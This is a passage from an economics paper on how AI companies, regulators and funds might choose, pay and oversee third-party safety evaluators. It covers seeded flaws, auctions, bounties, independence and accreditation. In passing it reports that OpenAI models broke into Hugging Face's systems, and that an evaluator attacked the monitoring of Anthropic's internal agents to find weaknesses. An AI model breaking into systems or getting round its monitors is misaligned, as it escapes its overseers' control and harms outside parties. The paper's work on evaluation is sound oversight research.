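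The paper also discusses a way of comparing pass-fail tests that Ball and Kattwinkel proposed in 2025. We can apply it to the tests with five and ten seeded flaws. If the buyer accepts a random 84% of those who pass the ten-flaw test, it accepts 74% of strong evaluators, the same as with the five-flaw test, but only 4.6% of weak ones instead of 8.7%. The ten-flaw test is therefore better even for a buyer who doesn't want to accept more strong evaluators. Pass marks of seven and eight on the ten-flaw test can't be ranked this way, so the better mark depends on the consequences of a wrong choice. Even a clearly more informative test can be the wrong one to ask for if a strong candidate would sometimes gain by looking weak.

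### Seeded flaws during the job

A qualifying test measures how well the staff an evaluator sends perform when they know they are being watched. The buyer can also plant flaws in the system the evaluator examines under the contract, to learn about the evaluator's effort as well as its skill.

Testing an evaluator with seeded flaws makes a clean report more useful. Suppose the evaluator is equally likely to be strong or weak, and the model has a 30% chance of having a real serious flaw. If the evaluator finds at least seven of ten seeded flaws and no real one, that chance falls to 9%. If it finds fewer than seven and no real one, the chance is still 19%.

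The buyer can also make payment depend on the result, so that an evaluator's profit depends on its capability. Without that link, no menu of prices could reveal how capable an evaluator is.

Chen, Xin and colleagues (2026), in *Error-Aware Reverse Auction Mechanism for Large Language Model Routing*, propose a rule of this kind for sending each question to one of several competing AI models. Each provider bids its cost and its chance of giving an acceptable answer. If an acceptable answer is worth V to the buyer, the provider's score is V times that chance, minus the cost, and the highest score wins. The buyer then checks the winner's answer. If it is acceptable, the buyer pays the winner V minus the runner-up's score. If it isn't, the winner pays the buyer the runner-up's score.

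Suppose that catching every real flaw is worth $1 million. A strong evaluator catches 80% of flaws at a cost of $600,000, and a weak one catches 40% at a cost of $300,000. Their scores, which are expected value minus cost, are $200,000 and $100,000. The strong evaluator wins and receives $100,000 for each of ten seeded flaws it finds, minus the weak evaluator's score of $100,000. It expects to receive $700,000 and make a profit of $100,000. If the weak evaluator had claimed to catch 80%, it would have won with a score of $500,000. But after the strong evaluator's score was deducted, it would have expected to receive only $200,000 for work that cost it $300,000.

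Chen and colleagues show that even when the buyer's check is imperfect, providers do best to report the surplus they expect, given how they think the buyer will judge them. But if the check is too generous and competition is weak, the buyer can lose money. The buyer also has to commit to a method of judging before anyone bids. When the providers are evaluators, the main risk is that they may be better or worse at finding seeded flaws than real ones.

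An earlier auction bases pay on how events turn out instead of on planted flaws. In *Contracting Experts With Unknown Cost Structures* (Braverman and Oshri, 2018), experts with private research costs compete to forecast an event. The winner's pay depends on the probability it gives and the actual outcome, under a formula that makes an honest forecast its best choice. On average, the buyer gains as much as if the second-best expert worked for it directly and did exactly as told. The formula rewards accuracy whether the news is good or bad, but it needs an outcome that everyone can see, and a flaw in an AI model may stay hidden long after the evaluator needs to be paid.

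### Comparing tests and performance pay

The table compares these methods in the 80% market, excluding the cost of the tests and seeded flaws. For performance pay, we assume that the evaluator's reward matches the value of its work on average.

| Method | Buyer's average gain |
|---|---|
| Price competition without a test | $410,000 |
| Ten-flaw qualifying test | $566,000 |
| Perfect qualifying test | $607,000 |
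| Performance pay, highest score wins | $364,000 |
| Performance pay with a minimum score of $700,000 | $527,000 |

Without a minimum score, performance pay is worse for the buyer than an ordinary price competition, even though the evaluator that creates the most surplus always wins. Strong evaluators keep the extra value they create above the runner-up's score. A minimum score lets the buyer recover much of that value, but leaves the buyer without an evaluator a quarter of the time. A qualifying test reveals skill without the buyer having to pay higher rents for the information.

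In theory, the buyer could match the perfect test by adding a bet to the contract. An evaluator that claims to be strong would receive an extra $30,000 if it found at least seven of ten seeded flaws, and pay back about $218,000 otherwise. On average, a strong evaluator would break even, while a weak one would lose about $205,000, slightly more than the $200,000 it could gain by winning the contract with a false claim. The bet works even though the ten-flaw test is imperfect, because evaluators know their own skill.

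But one strong evaluator in eight would owe $218,000 through bad luck, and a small nonprofit could hardly sign such a contract. Paying separately for each flaw reduces the risk. In the earlier $1 million example, the standard deviation of the strong evaluator's payment would be about $400,000 with a single all-or-nothing flaw and $126,000 with ten separate flaws. Performance pay also can't motivate an evaluator that accepts no fee, such as Transluce in its pilot with OpenAI, so the buyer has to rely on tests.

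### Bounties

A bounty pays whoever finds a flaw, so the buyer doesn't have to choose an evaluator. It attracts skilled searchers, because they expect to win more often, but it also attracts unskilled searchers whose costs are low.

Suppose there is a 30% chance of a real flaw, and a strong evaluator would spend $300,000 on a search that finds the flaw 80% of the time if it exists. Even without competition, the company must offer a bounty of at least $1.25 million to bring that evaluator in. At that bounty, a weak evaluator that finds the flaw 40% of the time can expect to receive $150,000 on average, so it also joins if its cost is $100,000. If the bounty is between about $833,000 and $1.25 million, only the weak evaluator searches. A bounty therefore attracts evaluators in order of capability per dollar, which we have seen is a poor guide to value minus cost.

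Another problem is that searchers may be looking for a flaw that doesn't exist. *Artificial Bugs for Crowdsearch* (Gersbach, Pitsuwan and Blieske, 2024) suggests planting a flaw with its own prize. In a version of the paper's example, two people have search costs spread evenly between zero and $100,000. A real flaw exists half the time, each searcher finds it half the time when there is one, and finding it is worth $200,000 to the company. With a prize budget of $50,000, each person searches with probability 12% and the company gains about $8,800. If the company offers about $34,000 for the real flaw and $16,000 for an easy planted one, each searches with probability 22% and the gain rises to $11,100.

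Gersbach and colleagues prove that one seeded flaw is enough for this purpose, and that it helps only if the budget is tight. In the example, a budget of about $94,000 would make it unnecessary. Every searcher finds the ideal seeded flaw here, so it can't test skill, though a harder one could. The paper cites evidence that fewer than a quarter of the reports sent to major bounty platforms are valid, and suggests starting with reports from people who also found the seeded flaw.

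Bounties suit systems that many people can examine safely. They are harder to use for confidential models, because each extra tester needs access, which raises the risk of a leak. A company could use a public bounty to find promising testers and then give a few of them a qualifying test for the confidential work.

### Keeping the verdict out of the payment

Payment tied to findings can bias an evaluator. An evaluator paid for every flaw it reports has a reason to present trivial problems as serious ones, and one paid more for a clean report has a reason to ignore flaws. This is a good argument for fixed fees, and OpenAI's rule against payments that depend on results excludes both incentives.

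Seeded flaws allow a narrower rule on pay. Whoever planted the flaws knows the right answers, so the buyer can pay the evaluator a bonus for finding them and deduct money for flagging harmless decoys. The evaluator earns the same whether it calls the client's own model safe or dangerous. OpenAI's rule might still forbid such a bonus if "results" includes the seeded part of the test, so the contract would have to treat that part separately from the evaluation of the client's model.

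The bonus can still distort the work. An evaluator that knows there are ten planted flaws may stop after finding ten, so the company shouldn't reveal the number. If planted flaws look different from real ones, the evaluator may learn to look for the planted kind. The company might also plant flaws that suit a favourite evaluator, or tell it where to look, so a separate organisation should plant the flaws and keep the answers.

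That organisation also needs to record which flaws were planted before the test begins. Otherwise, a company embarrassed by a real flaw could claim to have planted it. Gersbach and colleagues describe several ways to prove what was planted. A notary could hold a sealed description, or the company could publish a cryptographic commitment, a code that hides the description but makes it impossible to change later. A zero-knowledge proof would convince searchers at the start that a planted flaw exists without revealing where it is, but this method is still difficult to apply to real software.

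The company must also keep the planted flaws from reaching the public. Planting them in a separate copy of the model reduces this risk, but the evaluator must not be able to tell the copies apart. Otherwise it could assign its best people to the seeded copy and everyone else to the real one.

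## When the buyer does not want the most capable evaluator

Planting flaws to find the most capable evaluator makes sense only if the buyer wants that evaluator. We have assumed so far that the buyer's value, v(q), rises with capability, q. But the optimal mechanism depends on the buyer's values, whatever they are, and v(q) can fall as q rises when the buyer is the company under evaluation and a discovered flaw delays its product.

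### When finding a flaw costs the company money

Suppose a model has a 25% chance of a serious flaw. If an evaluator finds it before release, the company must delay the launch and fix the model, which costs $4 million. If nobody finds it, the flaw causes $24 million of harm, $2 million to the company and $22 million to other people. Any outside report, good or bad, is worth $1 million to the company because it reassures customers.

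Finding the flaw therefore saves the company $2 million but costs it $4 million. In millions of dollars, an evaluation is worth

1 + 0.25 × q × (2 − 4) = 1 − 0.5q

to the company, and

0.25 × q × (24 − 4) = 5q

to society. (The social figure leaves out the $1 million, on the assumption that the company wins those customers from rivals.)

| | Weak evaluator | Strong evaluator |
|---|---|---|
| Share of flaws found | 20% | 80% |
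| Cost | $200,000 | $600,000 |
| Value to the company | $900,000 | $600,000 |
| Company's value minus cost | $700,000 | $0 |
| Value to society | $1 million | $4 million |
| Society's value minus cost | $800,000 | $3.4 million |

The company would choose the weak evaluator even if both worked for free. A test with seeded flaws would only help it confirm that it had found the weak one.

The same thing happens when costs are hidden. In our earlier market with two bidders, an evaluator with a cost of c million dollars caught a share q = 0.1 + 0.6c of flaws. Society's value is again 0.5 + 3c, which favours a fixed-price lottery. The company's value is 0.95 − 0.3c, so its virtual surplus is 0.95 − 2.3c. Because this falls with cost, the company does best with a price auction and a reserve price of about $413,000. It then hires nobody 34% of the time. When it does hire, the winner catches 21% of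 flaws on average, compared with 40% under the lottery.

The example assumes that the company must act on a finding, perhaps because the evaluator can publish it. If the company could suppress the finding and release the model on schedule, it would. It would then hire the cheapest evaluator, because capability would make no difference to it, and society would gain nothing from a better one. Publication rights make a capable evaluator more useful to the public, but they also give this company a reason not to hire one.

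### Why a company might still want a strong evaluator

Capability becomes valuable to the company once a missed flaw costs it more than the $4 million delay. The strong evaluator is worth its extra $400,000 only if a missed flaw costs the company at least $6.7 million, or 28% of the total harm. Lawsuits, lost customers and higher insurance premiums could all raise the company's loss to that level. Its managers' concern for safety could have the same effect if they counted each dollar of harm to outsiders as a 21-cent loss to the company.

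AI companies do say they value good evaluations. According to the Frontier Model Forum, outside assessments can build confidence in its members' safety claims and supplement the members' own expertise. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) describes these assessments as additional evidence about what models can do and how well safeguards work.

Some companies have acted as if they want a capable evaluator. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes how a METR employee spent three weeks attacking the systems that monitor Anthropic's internal AI agents and found several vulnerabilities that the company hadn't known about. Anthropic later gave a METR team longer access. OpenAI let METR and another research group, Redwood Research, investigate how its models had broken into Hugging Face's systems, and extended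 their visit from two days to six.

A company can hire a strong evaluator and still get a weak evaluation. In the Hugging Face investigation, the evaluators could not query the model involved. Whatever OpenAI's reasons, a company that limits access can still use the evaluator's well-known name to reassure customers. The company can also choose when to invite outsiders, and Charnock and colleagues warn that companies may be more willing to commission one-off reviews when they expect good results.

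Customers put only limited pressure on companies to hire better evaluators, because they have trouble judging evaluations. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026) notes that customers use test scores as a stand-in for abilities they can't assess directly. They are probably no better at assessing whoever ran the test. In our example, the company would prefer the strong evaluator only if its report brought in $700,000 more business than the weak evaluator's.

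Insurers might be better judges, but most can't help yet. An opinion piece in Fortune (2026) argues that independent verification could create a market for insuring frontier AI risks, which are hard to insure today because insurers have no trusted outside assessments. Good evaluations would therefore have to come before the insurance that is supposed to encourage them.

Because of information rents, liability has to be much heavier when costs are hidden. In the market with two evaluators, the company would give up price competition only if a missed flaw cost it more than $17.3 million, or 72% of the total harm.

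A cheaper remedy is to test earlier. Charnock and colleagues point out that evaluators can examine a model while it is still being trained, without delaying its release. If a repair at that stage cost $1 million instead of $4 million, the company's value would be 1 + 0.25q. The company would then prefer the strong evaluator at equal prices, but not if it charged $400,000 more.

### How companies have responded to findings

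The best evidence on whether companies act on outsiders' findings comes from *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, a November 2026 study from Harvard's Belfer Center. Its researchers collected 1,120 findings from 449 evaluation reports that government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations had published since March 2023. They judged that 211 of these findings were adverse, concerned an identifiable model or developer, and might pose a hazard under the developers' own safety frameworks.

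Of these, 179 met the study's criteria for significant risk. For 154 of them (86%), the researchers found no specific and proportionate public response from the company. To count, a response had to be a concrete step, such as a new safeguard or a change to the model, and the company had to credit the finding explicitly.

This definition probably makes companies look less responsive than they are. A company that quietly fixed a flaw, or announced a fix without saying who had found the problem, counts as not having responded. Many of the reports also came from outsiders the companies hadn't hired, and companies may listen more closely to evaluators they have chosen and briefed. So we can't infer from the 86% how often companies ignore the evaluators they hire.

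The researchers found only 25 repairs that met their criteria, which weakens the argument from customers and insurers. A company that expected customers and insurers to reward good evaluations would have every reason to advertise its repairs. The figure is weaker evidence about managers' private concern for safety, which could lead to repairs that nobody outside the company hears about.

The response rate also affects how much a more capable evaluator is worth to society. If companies acted on only 14% of findings, the strong evaluator's advantage in our example would shrink from $3 million to about $420,000, barely more than its extra cost. Governments have done little to force a response. The Belfer Center study found that policymakers had taken up 40 of the 211 adverse findings, and only one case involved binding action.

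### Independence is a separate trait

An evaluator can be cheap and capable and still be a bad choice, because it may not report what it finds. If a strong evaluator finds 80% of flaws but leaves three quarters of those out of its report, the public learns of only 20%, the same as from a weak evaluator that finds 20% and reports them all. Independence is the willingness to report a flaw when staying silent would pay better. A buyer that knew every evaluator's cost and capability still couldn't tell which ones were independent.

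Price competition tends to favor less independent evaluators. Suppose that reporting a serious flaw costs an evaluator $1 million in future work from the same client. With a 25% chance of a flaw, a strong and honest evaluator expects to report one in 20% of its jobs, so it has to charge an extra $200,000 per job. A weak and honest one reports a flaw in 5% of its jobs and has to charge an extra $50,000, while one that never reports a flaw doesn't have to charge any extra. We saw earlier that publicity for discoveries can let strong evaluators bid less, but the fear of losing a client pushes their bids up.

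A qualifying test doesn't solve this problem. Nobody loses money when an evaluator reports a flaw that the buyer planted, so even the most compliant evaluator will report it.

Wanting the client's future business is only one threat to an evaluator's independence. Charnock and colleagues add that evaluators may grow close to a company's staff or hope to work there. They suggest rotating evaluators, making them wait before they join a company they have assessed, and requiring them to disclose conflicts of interest. The first two measures are burdensome in such a small field. A new team has to learn the company's systems from scratch, and a waiting period makes it harder to recruit people who might want to work at a laboratory later.

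Apollo Research doesn't let staff evaluate any organisation in which they have a financial interest, and it refuses work that would misrepresent its results. Rules like these deal with an individual's shares or an openly dishonest assignment, but they can't remove an evaluator's interest in getting its next contract.

### The Gujarat experiment

In the Indian state of Gujarat, heavily polluting factories must submit an environmental audit every year, and for a long time each factory chose and paid its own auditor. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year test of a different arrangement, run with the state's pollution regulator.

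The old market had driven prices very low. Factories paid about $480 on average for an audit, although taking all the required measurements at a typical textile plant cost about $800. Auditors and factories said a report could cost as little as $200. At such prices, many auditors presumably weren't measuring anything.

The experiment covered 473 factories. The researchers left about half of them under the old system and made several changes for the rest:

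- They assigned each factory an auditor at random.
- A central pool paid the auditors a fixed fee of about $900.
- Engineers from independent colleges made unannounced visits to repeat 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks. The researchers called these visits back-checks.
- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the back-checks. The most accurate half received $1,050 per audit, the next quarter $800 and the least accurate quarter $700.

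Near the end of the experiment, the engineers also checked factories under the old system, where 29% of audit readings falsely showed pollution within the legal limit. Auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the limit for particles in smoke, but the engineers found in their back-checks that 59% did. Most of the false readings were just below the limit, where they would attract little attention.

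The new arrangement reduced false reports of compliance by about 80%. Auditors who worked under both systems at once reported higher pollution when the pool paid them than when the factory did. Their independence therefore depended partly on the contract, and the improvement didn't come from finding more honest auditors.

The factories' average pollution also fell by 0.21 standard deviations, mainly because the dirtiest factories discharged cleaner water. The share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed. Duflo and colleagues explain that the regulator saved its harshest penalties for extreme violations, so factories slightly over the limit had less reason to clean up.

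The researchers couldn't separate the effects of the four changes because they introduced them together. But reported pollution jumped when accuracy pay began, which suggests that the bonus had its own effect. They tentatively estimated that the reform cost about $1,300 per factory and produced benefits of $7,300.

Gujarat began requiring random assignment in 2015, according to J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*. 3ie (2019), which funds evaluations of development programmes, reports that the regulator also acted on the recommendation to pay auditors a predetermined fee.

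### What carries over to AI

The finding most relevant to AI is that auditors in Gujarat reported differently depending on who chose and paid them. AI companies that hire their own evaluators create the same conflict of interest, even if those evaluators have much higher standards than the Gujarat auditors did.

The experiment also shows why combining reforms helps. Suppose an AI evaluator can keep $1 million of future business by hiding a flaw, and an equally strong second evaluator rechecks one job in five. The second evaluator finds the flaw 80% of the time, so the chance of exposure is 16%, and the penalty has to exceed $6.25 million to deter the first. If someone other than the company assigns the next job at random, hiding the flaw earns the first evaluator nothing, and a much smaller penalty is enough.

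However, back-checks are harder to interpret in AI. Pollution has a legal limit and a standard method of measurement, and engineers took about seven different readings at each factory. A model may have just one serious flaw. If a second evaluator finds a flaw that the first did not report, the first may have hidden it or honestly missed it, as even a strong evaluator does 20% of the time. If the second evaluator finds nothing either, the buyer has learned little about the first one's honesty. Seeding the client's system with known flaws avoids some of this ambiguity.

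Repeating the work is also expensive. At $600,000 for a strong evaluator, rechecking one job in five would add $120,000 to the average cost of an evaluation.

Random assignment worked in Gujarat partly because the auditors were interchangeable. The state had certified them, and 42 firms took part in the first year. Randomly assigning AI evaluators without regard to expertise might send biologists to test a model's ability to hack. Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors for more than a year at a time where they need to get to know a client. Longer assignments would suit evaluators who work inside AI companies.

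Finally, Gujarat's factories had reason to fear an honest report, because the regulator had cut off water or electricity to about one in ten of them in the year before the experiment. An honest report on an AI model may have no such consequence, so better reporting alone might not make models safer.

### Four possible buyers

The obvious response to a buyer's conflict of interest is to have someone else buy the evaluation. The main alternative buyers differ in what they want, what they know and whether they can keep to a rule.

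| Buyer | Whose values count | Can it judge quality? | Can it commit to a rule? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluated company | Its owners', plus any concern for the public | Yes, especially for tests of its own systems | Only weakly when a release is near |
| Regulator | The public's, as officials see them | Only if it can hire experts | Yes, if the law sets the rule |
| Pooled industry fund | Depends on who governs it | Yes, if it can find experts without conflicts | Yes, if companies have to contribute |
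| Donors | Their own view of the public interest | Often, in fields they know well | For the length of a grant |

The evaluated company knows the most about its own systems but has the worst incentives. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) compares this arrangement to credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, when a bank that didn't get the rating it wanted could go to another agency.

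A legal duty to buy an evaluation doesn't remove the conflict. Under a law passed in Illinois in 2026, large AI developers will have to hire an independent auditor every year, starting in 2028, but they will still choose which one. In our example, such a duty adds the same value to every evaluator's report, so the company still prefers the weak evaluator.

A regulator comes closest to considering everyone's losses, and it can choose the evaluator without paying for the evaluation. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority can order a review of a financial firm by an outside expert, at the firm's expense. Sometimes the authority appoints the expert itself, and sometimes it lets the firm do so, which leaves the choice with the conflicted buyer.

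Regulators may struggle to match AI companies' salaries, though the UK's AI Security Institute shows that a government can build a skilled team. Kalkar and colleagues suggest it may be wise to protect the body overseeing evaluators from government salary caps and changes in political leadership.

One proposal is to have a pooled fund buy the evaluations. Companies would have to pay into it, as American public companies pay for the board that oversees their auditors. A separate administrator would choose and pay the evaluators, and neither the companies nor the evaluators would help govern it. A company could object to an evaluator because of a documented conflict or a lack of qualifications, but it couldn't pick its own.

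Under this proposal, the fund would first reject bids that fell short on expertise, staffing or security, and then compare the costs of the rest. It could instead rotate work among the qualified evaluators. Our earlier results imply that the fund should rotate if capability still rises steeply with cost among the qualified bidders, and compare costs if those bidders are about equally capable.

A voluntary fund is more fragile. Meta funds its Oversight Board, which reviews the company's decisions about what users may post, through an irrevocable trust that started with $130 million. The trust protects the money already in it, but Kalkar and colleagues point out that the board still depends on Meta to keep adding more. If AI companies governed a fund jointly, they might also want strict evaluators for their rivals and lenient ones for themselves.

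Donors can pay an evaluator so that it doesn't depend on the company it evaluates for money, but they can't make the company give it access. A company that prefers weak evaluators can turn away a strong one even when a donor covers the full cost. Donors therefore have more influence where the evaluator can work with public models, or where a law guarantees access.

### The Forum's conditions

In September 2026, more than 100 researchers and leaders of organisations signed the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter on evaluators who work inside AI companies. It sets out five conditions:

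1. Evaluators should be independent and control what they write. AI companies should not own or govern them or have other significant business with them, and no payment should depend on the findings.
2. Companies should admit several evaluation organisations with different expertise, and let them say where they disagree.
3. Evaluators should be open about their methods, findings and access. Companies may redact only to protect a few critical interests, such as security and privacy, and only within a time limit.
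4. Companies should not retaliate over unwelcome findings, and evaluators should be confident that their funding will continue.
5. Evaluators should have the same access as senior employees who do comparable work.

The fourth condition most directly addresses the $1 million of lost business in our example, because an evaluator with secure funding has less to lose by reporting a flaw and no longer needs to charge extra for honesty. The fifth makes it harder for a company to hire a strong evaluator and then limit what the evaluator can find. Anthropic's agreement with Accenture seems to fall short of the first condition, because Accenture is also a major customer and business partner.

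The letter lets the companies choose their evaluators. An evaluator could meet every condition and still be bad at finding flaws, and a company that wanted such an evaluator could hire it.

### Accreditation and a body to oversee evaluators

Accreditation would limit that choice. Brundage and colleagues put credible oversight of auditors first among the requirements for their plan, partly to keep audits from becoming a formality. They want standard contract terms that stop companies from shopping for a friendly auditor, mandatory disclosure of financial ties, and waiting periods for people moving between auditors and AI companies. They also call for urgent work on ways to pay auditors that make them less dependent on the companies they audit.

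To estimate what accreditation would add in the market where capability rises with cost, suppose an accreditor admits only evaluators that catch at least 40% of flaws, which are those with costs above $500,000. Suppose also that two evaluators are available in every case. The table shows the average share of flaws caught, counting zero when the company hires nobody.

| | Company chooses and may hire nobody | Company chooses and must hire someone | Regulator draws lots |
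|---|---|---|---|
| No accreditation | 14% | 30% | 40% |
| Accredited evaluators only | 20% | 50% | 55% |

Accreditation does little on its own, because accredited evaluators are more expensive and the company hires nobody 55% of the time. Combined with a duty to hire, it raises the share of flaws caught to 50%. Taking the choice of evaluator away from the company adds only five more percentage points. A government that can't get random assignment through its legislature could therefore achieve most of the benefit with a strict entry standard and a duty to hire. It would still have to deal with independence, which this calculation leaves out.

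California has taken one of these steps. A law passed in September 2026 lets the state recognise qualified evaluation organisations, but it doesn't require AI companies to use them.

The accreditor also has to measure capability, and there is no agreed way to do this. Kalkar and colleagues propose starting with what an overseer can check now, such as technical expertise and quality management, and adding approved methods as researchers validate them. They would accredit evaluators only for particular kinds of work, so an evaluator accredited for AI tutors in classrooms would need separate accreditation to test for hacking skills.

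Under their plan, the overseer would also review some finished evaluations, including a random selection, and could order more testing at the evaluator's expense or withdraw its accreditation. It wouldn't carry out evaluations itself, because it would then be judging its competitors. These reviews could expose careless work and conclusions that the evidence doesn't support. To catch an evaluator that had left a flaw out of its records, the overseer would have to pay someone to test the model again.

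## Unknown cost distributions, few bidders and several winners

A regulator or a pooled fund would want better evaluators than a conflicted company does, but it would know no more about their costs. Virtual cost depends on the cost distribution F, and buyers have almost no data for estimating F. Even the public terms of the six embedded-evaluation agreements don't reveal what the work cost any of the evaluators.

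### Paying a share of the value

A buyer that knows nothing about costs may still know what the work is worth to it. Bergemann and colleagues propose that the buyer pay a fixed share of that value and let the evaluator decide how much work to do.

In the earlier job, w weeks of an expert's time are worth 10√w, in units of $10,000. If the company offers to pay half of that value, an evaluator whose costs are $10,000 a week earns the most by working 6.25 weeks. That work is worth $250,000, so the company pays $125,000 and keeps the other $125,000. If the company had known the evaluator's cost, it could have bought 25 weeks at cost and kept $250,000. With an evaluator whose costs are $20,000 a week, the company keeps $62,500, compared with $125,000 if it had known the cost. The company gets exactly half of the full-information gain whatever the weekly cost is.

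More generally, if value is proportional to w^σ, with σ between 0 and 1, the best share to offer is σ. The buyer then keeps a fraction σ^(σ/(1 − σ)) of what it would gain if it knew the evaluator's cost and paid no rent. No other rule guarantees a larger fraction, and it is never below 1/e, or about 37%. If the weekly cost may also rise as the job gets longer, the best share and the guarantee in our example both fall to 41%.

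The guarantee doesn't hold when evaluators have fixed costs. An evaluator with a fixed cost of $150,000 and a weekly cost of $10,000 would earn only $62,500 towards its fixed cost, so it would turn the offer down. The company would then gain nothing, even though hiring the evaluator could have created $100,000 of surplus.

A single job that can't be made larger or smaller is also difficult. Bergemann and colleagues cite earlier results on pricing one object, which carry over to a buyer that draws its price offer at random. If the surplus from the job could be anywhere between $100,000 and $1 million, the buyer can guarantee itself 30% of it on average. If the surplus could be as low as $10,000, the guarantee falls to 18%. (The formula is 1/(1 + ln h), where h is the largest possible surplus divided by the smallest.)

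### Satisfying a sceptical board

A company's procurement manager may have a rough estimate of costs that the board doesn't trust. *Robust Procurement* (Mishra, Patil and Pavan, 2026) studies a buyer in this position. The board will approve only the payment rules with the best worst-case result, and the manager picks the one among them that does best if the estimate is right.

If only the cost distribution is in doubt, the solution is the usual optimal contract with a minimum amount of work, set at the amount that would be efficient for the most expensive possible evaluator. Suppose the company faces one evaluator, and the manager thinks its weekly cost is equally likely to be anywhere between $10,000 and $20,000. At $20,000 a week, 6.25 weeks would be efficient. An evaluator whose weekly cost is above $15,000 therefore does 6.25 weeks for $125,000, while a cheaper one does the same amount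 of work as under the usual optimal contract.

| Payment rule | Company's average gain if the estimate is right | Company's gain in the worst case |
|---|---|---|
| Half of the value | $87,000 | $63,000 |
| Optimal contract for the estimated distribution | $137,000 | $111,000 |
| Optimal contract with a minimum of 6.25 weeks | $134,000 | $125,000 |
| Full information | $173,000 | $125,000 |

The minimum costs the company about $4,000 on average and raises its worst-case gain by $14,000, but it depends on the board's figure for the highest possible cost. If the board thinks evaluators could cost $40,000 a week, the minimum falls to 1.6 weeks and the guaranteed gain to $62,500. Bergemann and colleagues object to worst-case rules for this reason and prefer to guarantee a fraction of the possible gain.

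Neither approach allows for hidden capability. Bergemann and colleagues assume that the buyer knows what any amount of work is worth. Mishra and colleagues let the buyer be unsure of the value, but assume that it doesn't depend on the evaluator's private information. Suppose a company assumes an evaluation is worth $250,000 and pays half of that, $125,000. If the evaluator is weak and the work is worth only a quarter of the assumed value, or $62,500, the company loses $62,500.

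### Capping the bids

With several bidders, the buyer can leave more of the pricing to competition, but it should still cap the bids. Palazzotto and Cristi (2026), in *At What Cost?*, study auctions in which the lowest bidder wins and receives its bid. If the buyer has to accept the lowest bid however high it is, there are equilibria in which everyone bids so high that differences in cost hardly matter, and an evaluator with a cost of $600,000 is almost as likely to win as one with a cost of $200,000. Adding low-cost bidders doesn't rule out these equilibria. A company that must hire an evaluator before it can release a model is close to having to accept the lowest bid at any price.

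Suppose the company knows only that costs lie between $100,000 and $1 million, and that it could get the work done some other way for $1 million. Without a cap, the work could cost up to ten times what it would if the cheapest evaluator always did it. A cap of $1 million reduces this worst-case ratio to 2.2, and the best cap, about $600,000, reduces it to 1.7. Under a mild condition on how the company draws the cap, drawing it at random or keeping it secret can help only by a limited factor.

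These ratios compare the cost of doing the work, not the price the company pays. Falling back on the company's own staff is also a problem for safety evaluations, because the company then has no outside evaluation.

### Two or three bidders

If n evaluators have costs spread evenly between zero and $1 million, the lowest cost averages 1/(n + 1) million dollars and the second-lowest averages 2/(n + 1) million dollars. A buyer that pays the second-lowest cost therefore leaves the winner an average profit of 1/(n + 1) million dollars. If the work is worth $1 million to the buyer, the best reserve price is $500,000, and the table also shows how much this reserve adds to the buyer's gain.

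| Evaluators | Average payment without a reserve | Winner's average profit | Each evaluator's expected profit per auction | Buyer's extra gain from the best reserve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | $667,000 | $333,000 | $167,000 | $83,000 |
| 3 | $500,000 | $250,000 | $83,000 | $31,000 |
| 4 | $400,000 | $200,000 | $50,000 | $13,000 |
| 5 | $333,000 | $167,000 | $33,000 | $5,000 |
| 10 | $182,000 | $91,000 | $9,000 | Under $100 |

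A buyer with two qualified bidders could pay to train a third. If the buyer already uses the best reserve price, the third evaluator adds about $115,000 to its gain from each contract, and a fourth would add $81,000. If training the third costs $1 million, the buyer would recover that after nine contracts. A company that buys two evaluations a year might not wait that long, but several companies could share the expense, since all would benefit.

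With two bidders, a reserve price reduces the total gain to the buyer and the evaluators by $83,000 per contract. Adding a third bidder without a reserve price raises the total by the same amount. A government should therefore favor training more evaluators over setting a tough reserve price, even though the buyer can set a reserve price immediately and at no cost.

The new evaluator also has to stay in business. With three bidders and no reserve price, each expects to earn $83,000 per auction, half as much as with two. If it costs an evaluator more than that to keep its staff and security ready between contracts, one of the three will eventually leave. Training also achieves little if the new firm recruits its experts from the existing two. And where cheap evaluators tend to be weak, an extra bidder can make a price auction worse, as we saw earlier, unless the buyer sets a floor. (In a scoring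 auction, the number of bidders can also change which type the buyer should favour.)

### When the bidders collude

Two evaluators can collude much more easily than ten can. Suppose they agree that the one with the lower cost will always bid to win and the other will bid $1 million. Without a reserve price, the winner receives $1 million and the buyer gains nothing.

If the two bidders collude, a buyer with a reserve price of $500,000 still gains $375,000 on average, compared with $417,000 if they compete. This protection against collusion is probably a better reason to set a reserve price than the extra $83,000 the buyer gains from honest bidders. A buyer that strongly suspects collusion should lower the reserve to about $423,000. It would then gain an average of $385,000 from colluding bidders and $410,000 from honest ones, but it would hire nobody a third of the time.

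A third evaluator outside the agreement also limits how much collusion raises the payment. If two of three evaluators collude and there is no reserve price, the average payment rises from $500,000 to $583,000, rather than to $1 million.

As with honest bidders, the reserve price is no longer effective if evaluators expect a second chance to bid. Palazzotto and Cristi describe how Japan's national government keeps the maximum price secret in its construction auctions and asks suppliers to bid again if every bid is above it.

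### Why overlap defeats a single score

A company may want several evaluators to examine the same model. Suppose A finds 80% of serious flaws, B finds 50% and C finds 70%. B uses different methods from A, so it finds half of the flaws A misses and adds ten percentage points. C works much like A, which also finds nearly all the flaws C finds, so C adds only two points.

Suppose A, B and C charge the same, and a company can afford only one of B and C. It should hire C if it has no other evaluator, and B if it has already hired A. Any score that gives B and C one number each must get one of these cases wrong, even if the company knows every evaluator's capability exactly.

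Kleinberg and Raghu (2015), in *Team Performance with Test Scores*, show how large the error can be. Suppose there are many groups of 11 evaluators. Each group covers its own 11 kinds of flaw, and each member finds ten of them, missing a different one. Ten evaluators from the same group find 11 kinds between them, while ten from different groups find 100. Kleinberg and Raghu prove that for any score, there is a pool of candidates in which the ten highest scorers all come from one group, even though a team that finds 100 kinds was available.

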